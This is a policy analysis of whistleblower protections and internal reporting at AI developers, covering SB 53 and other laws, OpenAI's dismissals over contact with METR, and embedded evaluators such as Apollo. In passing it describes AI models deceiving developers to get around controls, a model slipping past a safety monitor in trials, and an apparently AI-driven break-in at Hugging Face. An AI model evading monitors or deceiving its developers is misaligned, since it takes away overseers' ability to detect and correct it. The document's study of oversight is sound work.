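If his job matters more to him than full disclosure, c is larger than b, and his best choice is to tell the evaluator nothing, even though the line is still at one half on average. She would learn more under a strict rule that clearly allowed him to share 30 percent. Less uncertainty about the line does less harm. If he knows only that it is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, he will tell her 40 percent, as long as c is more than three-fifths of b.

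The model leaves out that real employees can ask what is allowed. But asking protects them only if the answer binds whoever later decides whether to dismiss them. Balesni said he had checked with his managers throughout, and if he did, that did not prevent his dismissal. Some people will also take the risk because their conscience matters more to them than their job, but a company that relies on them will hear from very few of its staff.

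OpenAI probably had reasons for saying so little. Employers seldom discuss dismissals publicly, because they may have to defend them in court and because former employees are entitled to some privacy. OpenAI could still have told its staff which rules the three had broken without saying how. A sentence such as "do not discuss company work in chats that delete themselves" would have reassured everyone who had never done so. Instead, three weeks passed before a newspaper reported that Signal was part of the problem.

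It is unknown how much the dismissals frightened people. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but they no longer worked there and had an interest in saying so. Forlini described a continuing debate inside OpenAI about the firings, so not everyone had fallen silent. A drop in messages from staff to METR would be weak evidence of fear, since the investigation that produced many of them was over. METR declined to comment to NPR, perhaps because it had nothing to add or because it was wary of criticizing a company whose permission it needs to do its work.

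Fear could keep METR from learning about flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research tested the system for three weeks in July and August, and METR reported weaknesses in the version it examined. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI told METR it had fixed those that affected the system then in use, but that METR had not evaluated this claim. The fixes may well work, but if one did not, OpenAI's own engineers would be the people most likely to notice. After 1 October, an engineer whose manager ignored her concern would have to think hard before telling METR.

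If Wang's account is complete, she reported her mistake within minutes and lost her job, so the next OpenAI employee who opens the wrong email by accident may decide to close it and tell nobody. American pilots, by contrast, can usually avoid a penalty if they report their own mistakes to NASA within ten days.

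## Laws that protect staff who report AI risks, and whether protection works

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but an AI company can take a serious risk without breaking any law. The signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter had little protection because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

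The wording of Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI shows how lawyers work around the gap. Kim says xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. In his complaint, quoted in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of legal violations, according to the opening summary of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Kim's lawyers therefore had good reason to present his warnings about what a chatbot might do as warnings that his employer would break the law. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

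Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is California's attempt to close the gap for AI staff. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC, about three months after Kim lost his job.

### What SB 53 protects

The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not punish a "covered employee" for certain reports, or use a contract or policy to prevent them. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

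1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death, injury or property loss.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

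A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

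SB 53 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The first ground covers dangers that break no law. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called this a bold new step, but the San Francisco Public Press found that federal aviation, car and railway laws had long protected reports of lawful hazards and also covered contractors.

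The newspaper also seems to have misread SB 53 when it reported that the law protects almost nobody until harm has occurred. Three of the four critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but that list defines whose jobs the law covers. Employees in those jobs may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which can be foreseeable before anyone is hurt.

The second ground may prove more useful. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large company that violates its published framework therefore breaks the law, and an employee who reports the violation is reporting an illegal act.

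Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. According to *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025), it is unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

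Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, which staff need only good faith to use. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in a report. These deadlines may reassure staff who doubt that reporting will achieve anything, but a company could meet the monthly requirement by repeatedly saying that the report is still under review.

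An employee who sues must first show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. This helps employees in disputes about motive, where the company holds most of the records. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. In deciding whether to grant relief, the court must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees, but Luskin objects that the law does not specify back pay or damages and allows companies to require private arbitration. Plaintiffs can still use remedies in other California laws.

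### An evaluator, an engineer and a contractor

The evaluator from section one, who saw a monitor miss attempts in two of six day-long trials, is almost certainly a covered employee, but her protection may depend on whom she tells. Telling her own manager would count as a protected report, but telling only the release manager might not, because he may have no authority over her and no safety duties of his own.

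She would also have to connect the two misses to a possible catastrophe. A model that slips past its monitor is escaping control, but she may not have reasonable cause to think that this could kill 50 people. The second ground suits her better. If the company's published safety summary presents the monitor as reliable for long jobs, she can report a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The company could reply that it made the statement in good faith, but that argument becomes difficult once she has told a manager in writing about the misses. Describing them only as "a small question about trial length" would give her much less protection.

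Suppose a product engineer who doesn't work on safety sees the same logs. SB 53 does not protect him if he reports a danger that breaks no law, nor does it entitle him to use the anonymous channel. California's general whistleblower law still protects him if he reports a legal violation, including a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. Much like Kim, he therefore has to find an illegal act in what worries him. If he maintains the monitoring software, he could argue that his job includes "addressing" the risk, but he might not learn whether a court agrees until after he has lost his job.

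SB 53 covers only employees, so it would not protect a contractor who ran the six trials and knew as much as the evaluator. Early drafts included contractors, and a panel of experts convened by the governor had recommended protecting them. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which also reported that they often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the late changes.

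### Would it have covered contact with METR?

SB 53 would probably not have protected Tomek Korbak for talking to the evaluator METR. His work on monitoring probably made him a covered employee, but METR is not on the list of people staff may report to. The law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but gives their staff no right to speak to those assessors.

Korbak might have a case under SB 53 if he had separately told a manager about a catastrophic danger or a broken safety commitment. If he could show that this report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. The same would apply to Mikita Balesni. He says he checked with his managers throughout, but asking permission to talk to outsiders is not reporting a danger. Nothing public shows that either man made a report that SB 53 protects.

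An OpenAI employee with the same information would have had stronger legal protection under SB 53 if they had taken it to California's Attorney General. His office was already investigating the break-in at Hugging Face and had served a subpoena on OpenAI two days before the dismissals, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). That office has more power to act than METR but is probably less able to understand the evidence. A lawyer there may struggle to judge whether a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, whereas METR's staff do such work for a living.

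The break-in also shows how high SB 53's thresholds are. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the law did not require the break-in to be reported. The duty to report an incident depends largely on the harm done. SB 53 might still have protected an employee who warned of an attack beforehand, since she would need only reasonable cause to fear something much worse, but the state's position would probably make her less sure of that.

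OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman in October, asking him to protect whistleblowers. Employees cannot rely on that letter in court.

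### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, in December 2025. The act relies on an existing state law to protect staff. That law covers anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", including former employees and many independent contractors. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require workers to have safety duties. The engineer and the contractor would both be better protected in New York than in California.

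The European Union's AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports of violations of the Act. Each member state has to put the directive into national law. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others, and requires employers to justify any harm done to a person who reported. It also allows staff to go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The directive covers breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, so it doesn't protect staff who report a danger that is entirely lawful. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that fails to do this is in breach of EU law.

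The AI Office, which enforces those rules on the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with the office afterwards. An employee in San Francisco could send it a report about a model sold in Europe, but she might struggle to use a European country's employment law against an American employer.

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report illegal acts or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection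 Act*. They would first complain to the Department of Labor and could sue if it did not act, and no contract could waive these rights, according to congress.wiki. Luskin notes that the bill would also override arbitration agreements.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Dangers that break no law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees with safety duties | Only catastrophic ones | In force since January 2026 |
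| RAISE Act (New York) | Relies on general state law: employees and many contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | General law in force; RAISE due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants and others | No, but the AI Act makes many dangers unlawful | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current and former | Yes, if substantial and specific | Not law; no recorded progress between May 2025 and June 2026 |

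Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the committee that must consider the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Congress had not passed any of the wider bills on frontier AI by early December 2026 either, so any staff protections in them were still proposals. Federal action could also weaken existing protections. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the federal attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court.

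### What happens to employees who report

Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of reports from covered employees. A low count will be hard to interpret because, as in Edmondson's study of hospitals, it could mean either that there are few problems or that staff are reluctant to report them. The best evidence on whether protection works comes from older industries.

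*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of them than auditors or the securities regulator did. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties.

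The figure doesn't show how much reporting raises the risk of losing a job, because the study had no comparison group of similar employees who kept quiet. Some of those employees presumably also lost their jobs when the scandals broke. The sample also leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem after they reported it, since those cases never became public frauds. The study does describe what happened to people who exposed a major fraud under their own names, so it is a fair warning to anyone considering doing the same.

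Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to identifying a cause in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*. American states have raised unemployment benefits at different times. A higher benefit makes losing a job less costly without making a factory more dangerous. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees sent the federal workplace safety regulator more complaints when benefits rose. The main weakness is that states may change benefits when the local economy changes, which could affect safety or complaints in other ways. Still, the result is good evidence that some people stay silent because they cannot afford to be fired.

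The effect would probably be much smaller at an AI company. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in all. That is about two weeks' pay for an engineer earning $300,000 a year.

### Paying people to report

Some American laws also pay people who report. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. These cases are especially common in health care, because the government pays for so much of it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. This fits the idea that money encourages reporting but does not prove it, because health care differs from other industries in many ways.

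In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo tested the idea in a laboratory experiment where they controlled the rewards. Rewards made people significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken their other motives. The experiment isolates the effect of rewards better than the comparison between industries does, but its participants did not risk their careers. Butler and colleagues also found that the prospect of being judged by others discouraged reporting when the public was less aware of the harm. An AI evaluator may well be in that position, since few outsiders would understand why two missed attempts matter.

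SB 53 offers whistleblowers no financial awards, and it would be hard to make awards large enough to offset what employees could lose. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. SB 53 caps penalties for breaking its transparency rules at $1 million per violation, so the same share would be at most $300,000 per violation. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI. Awards also depend on penalties, so someone who reported a danger that broke no law would receive nothing.

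### Secrets, mistakes and delay

AI companies worry that protected staff will reveal trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly against the companies. Reports could also endanger the public, because a report about a model's help with biological weapons could be useful to someone who wants such weapons.

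SB 53 already deals with much of this by limiting who receives the reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety and national security before passing them to other parts of government. A leak or cyberattack could still expose secrets, but the risk is small. Excluding contractors adds little protection, since a contractor's report to the Attorney General would be just as confidential as an employee's. The exclusion also reduces the number of reports, which may have been what the companies cared about.

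Mistaken reports are a harder problem, because investigating them takes time and can delay a safe product. The reasonable cause standard protects an honest employee who turns out to be wrong, but not one who had no good grounds. Reasonable cause is well short of proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, overstated what SB 53 demands when saying that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to qualify. But an employee who reads the definition of catastrophic risk without a lawyer could easily reach the same conclusion and keep quiet.

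The False Claims Act, which offers cash awards to whistleblowers, provides some evidence on whether encouraging people to report attracts bad reports. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, those shares should have fallen. However, fraud usually leaves invoices that an investigator can check, and a prediction about what a model might do is much harder to verify.

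The objection about delay is the strongest, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an employee earning $400,000 a year spends three years out of work before a court decides her case, and has a 40 percent chance of winning. She has lost $1.2 million. Ordinary back pay would give her $480,000 on average, and the double back pay in the federal bill would give her $960,000. In general, if she wins with probability p and receives k times her lost pay, she breaks even on average only when

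pk ≥ 1.

Double back pay therefore makes up for an employee's loss, on average, only if she has at least an even chance of winning. This calculation leaves out legal costs, unvested equity and damage to her reputation, all of which would add to her loss. It also leaves out any new job she finds, which would reduce both the loss and the award.

SB 53's temporary relief is good in principle, because a court could reinstate an employee within weeks if it found reasonable cause to believe that the company had retaliated. But the company could still dismiss her for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation", and OpenAI similarly said that its 2026 dismissals were not about safety concerns. A judge would have to decide early, with few documents, whether the stated reason was genuine. The employee would also need the money and courage to go to court straight away, and Kim sued about nine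 months after xAI fired him. Continued pay during the dispute, which the nuclear regulator suggested in 1996, would reach her sooner, and an AI company could offer it without waiting for a new law.

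## Reporting channels and outside evaluators at AI developers

An employee who doubts a safety claim has to decide what to do long before any court could help her, and most of her options are inside the company. She can argue with her manager or use a formal reporting channel. At OpenAI, since late 2026, she may also be able to talk to an outside evaluator. How well each route works depends on the person who hears her concern, and that person may not be able to delay a release.

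### Two kinds of report at OpenAI

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to the background page for its *Raising Concerns Policy*. At the time, the company still made departing staff promise never to criticize it. The version of the policy dated 12 January 2026 covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and its definition of retaliation includes isolating someone for raising a concern.

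The policy separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI safety concerns", such as a gap in testing or a weak safeguard. OpenAI handles the two differently:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Aim of two business days | No stated time |
| Later news | An update within 30 days, in ordinary circumstances | Notice when the review is over |
| Who examines it | An investigator, after a check for conflicts of interest | The compliance team, with subject experts |
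| Whether the board hears | Its audit committee may, if the matter is serious | Its Safety and Security Committee may, "as appropriate" |
| Later check for retaliation | For some kinds of case, after 30 to 45 days | None stated |

When someone raises a safety concern at OpenAI, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team can leave the matter with them. If not, it can take the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation.

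It is useful to ask whether the person approving a release had heard about the evaluator's two failed trials. If he hadn't, he was deciding without enough information, and the compliance team should see that he gets it. NASA's launch director lacked this kind of information the night before Challenger flew. But once the decision-maker knows about the trials and approves the release anyway, the compliance team can close the report without anyone judging whether the monitor works.

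The two tracks also give the evaluator an incentive to allege misconduct rather than error. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, so she would get a reply within days if she accused the release manager of deliberately breaking the rules. If she says only that his trials were too short, her report goes to the track with no deadlines. Employees are already reluctant to criticize a colleague's competence, and the faster track requires them to question his honesty.

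OpenAI's policy has no separate procedure for complaints about executives. In a misconduct case, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager", and it is not obvious who that would be if the complaint were about the chief executive. The definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Every company needs that exception, but it leaves the problem the nuclear regulator's inspector general encountered, where people's ratings fell after they objected and nobody could show why.

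The policy's promises may also be hard to enforce. AIWI notes that internal policies create no legal rights unless they explicitly say so, and that American technology companies usually reserve full discretion over whom they employ. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that more than 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure can make internal reporting look more dangerous than it is, because if nearly everyone complains to the company first, nearly everyone who suffers retaliation will have done so too.

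OpenAI's policy lists using "non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. This helps OpenAI in its dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October, because that rule, at least, was in writing more than eight months before the dismissals. Staff may go to any outside authority, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first, but an outside evaluator does not count as an authority.

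### What the other developers have published

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an alert system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. AIWI found that the published rules for the anonymous channel cover only this policy. Anthropic's procedures for other kinds of wrongdoing were not public. Reports made through the anonymous channel go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and an employee who doesn't trust that officer can go to the board instead. People at outside research and evaluation organizations seem to be able to use the channel too.

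The route to the board is clearer than anything in OpenAI's policy, but the anonymous channel is for reports that Anthropic has broken its own rules. An evaluator who thinks the rules themselves are too weak would have to use the forum. In Argyris's terms, the protected channel accepts single-loop complaints but not double-loop ones.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private. Its reason, recorded in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), was that the policy applies only to xAI employees. This is a poor reason, because people deciding whether to join a company have an obvious interest in what happens to staff who object. Both xAI and Anthropic were still giving the same answer, that their policies were not public, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that November. A companion assessment,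 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), noted that Anthropic had nevertheless described its protections in some detail in the survey.

Before Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish theirs, named OpenAI as the only AI developer that had done so. By AIWI's count, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none, although the Future of Life Institute's assessors knew enough about Meta's policy in 2026 to call it reasonable on paper. Outsiders cannot easily tell who would investigate an executive at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, or whether the board would see the report. Employees may not know either, as AIWI says it has evidence that many AI company staff don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy. AIWI has a cause to promote, but Boeing's employees described much the same confusion and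 distrust to the FAA's panel.

### Why a quiet hotline is not good news

OpenAI's policy does not promise to publish how many people use the Integrity Line. In a 2020 study of internal hotlines at American companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller penalties. The association may not be causal, because good managers may both encourage reports and keep their companies out of court. The study also concerned ordinary corporate trouble, not catastrophes. Still, it is evidence against treating a low number of reports as a sign of health, which a company that published one would be tempted to do.

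As in Edmondson's hospitals, the number of reports also depends on how willing staff are to report. Suppose one company has 20 safety problems and its staff report 80 percent of them, while another has 60 and its staff report 10 percent. The second company appears to have fewer problems because it receives six reports rather than 16, but it misses 54 problems while the first misses four.

A company could publish more useful figures than the total number of reports without revealing trade secrets. The share of reports that are signed rather than anonymous, and the share that changed a decision, would help show whether people are afraid to report and whether reporting is futile.

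### Outsiders in the building

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued for closer access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model, and outsiders can hardly learn about those without meeting the people who follow them.

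Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

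At the end of September OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", as Turner, Scorah and Koch noted in their attack on self-policing. The Accord is much easier to keep than Altman's pledge, because a company could partner with an evaluator while showing it very little.

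On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations:

| Evaluator | Scale or subject | A condition that affects independence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to |
| METR | One very large training run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | It may publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
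| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible and praised the choice of evaluators, but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

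### What an employee could tell Apollo

Apollo explained its terms publicly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to do so an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz quotes the terms on publication, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes those on contact with staff. Together they work roughly like this:

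1. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive.
2. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
3. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
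4. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Suppose the evaluator with the two failed trials works at OpenAI and is not on the approved list. If she approached Apollo, OpenAI would find out before Apollo learned anything about her trials. The Integrity Line would at least let her stay anonymous. If she is on the list, she can speak freely in the meeting, but Apollo's request for confirmation may reveal that she was the source, because nobody else ran the monitor for a full day.

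It would be more useful for her to tell Apollo where to look. If Apollo then finds the logs or repeats the trials, it no longer needs her word or OpenAI's confirmation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees are valuable to outside researchers because they "help you find your blind spots". Her guidance helps only if Apollo is allowed to see the logs.

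Requiring confirmation is defensible, because an employee may know only part of a story and OpenAI has reason to keep a remark made over lunch from appearing in a public report as a finding. The weakness is that the company under assessment does the confirming. A board committee could do it instead.

The approved list also has the advantage of clarity, since the three dismissed researchers had asked for clear rules on working with outsiders. An employee on the list knows that she may talk to Apollo, whereas Tomek Korbak could not be sure that he was allowed to talk to METR. She may still hesitate, because Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo according to Korbak and colleagues, says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

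The right to disclose a refusal improves on OpenAI's old exit contracts, which forbade people from mentioning that the contracts existed. Readers of Apollo's report may not learn what an employee said, but they can learn that OpenAI would not confirm it. In Argyris's terms, the subject may stay undiscussable, but the public can find out that it is.

Transluce has a different protection, which is that its complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, where it can also take disputes about access. For someone who wants to stop a bad release, reaching that committee may be more useful than reaching the newspapers. But Transluce's published terms give it access to models, test records and safety documents, and do not mention interviews with staff. Von Arx said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

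### The dispute over access

Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. This may be the most important gap, because an evaluator who could read those messages might find an engineer's doubt without the engineer having to come forward. But staff who knew that outsiders were reading might write less or move to other channels, and then the company's own managers would also learn less.

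OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has valuable secrets to protect, so it is sensible to begin with small teams and limited permissions.

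Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the scope of the arrangement. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

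OpenAI's announcement had offered more than one model for the first stage ("selected public and unreleased models"). The access was narrower than announced if Meinke described it correctly. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to widen access later, in which case the dispute would be partly about timing. Apollo knew the work's limits when it accepted. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

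Meinke could complain in public because OpenAI does not employ him. But Apollo needs the company's consent for every further document, so it too has something to lose by speaking out. This matters beyond one pilot because OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models and that outside groups such as Apollo can do so instead.

### Who can stop a release

When a doubt reaches the compliance team or an evaluator, someone still needs the power to act on it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked whether the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies give anyone that power. They scored each document against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

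The median score for risk governance, which includes a company's culture, committees and audits, was 20 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, so higher scores were achievable. At least half of the companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

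Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. The scores also record only whether a commitment is present, regardless of its quality. A company where engineers stop releases every month could score badly because nobody had written the practice down. Boeing, with its reporting portal and "Seek, Speak & Listen" campaign, would probably have scored quite well on encouraging people to speak up.

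The two best-known frameworks specify who decides. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework left the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designated, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and the board could reverse it. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision jointly to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither gave an individual evaluator the power to delay anything.

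In September 2026, however, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, over safety concerns that researchers had raised, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated digest of coverage by 15 outlets. This is a serious point in OpenAI's favor, because giving up a planned product is a much bigger sacrifice than endorsing a petition. But the researchers may only have had to report that the model failed a test whose pass mark OpenAI had set in advance. If they instead had to argue against managers who wanted to launch, the cancellation is better evidence that people there can object and win, and it would be worth knowing what has happened to their careers since.

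In December, Anthropic introduced an automatic 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model, and it postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027, EconoTimes reported. A fixed wait gives evaluators time to run day-long trials without having to ask anyone to move a date.

Under OpenAI's policy, the compliance team tracks each concern and tells the person who raised it when the review is over, but it shares the outcome only "to the extent appropriate". The policy does not require the team to give that person written reasons, which a dissenting engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would receive. It also does not require anyone to show the objection to the person who signs off on the release.

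OpenAI could change this by adding two sentences to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the safety framework required by California's SB 53. The sentences would promise that whoever approves a release will see every unresolved objection and answer it in writing. Ignoring an objection would then violate SB 53, which would protect an employee who reported the violation. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework, but a missing written answer would be easier to prove than most violations.
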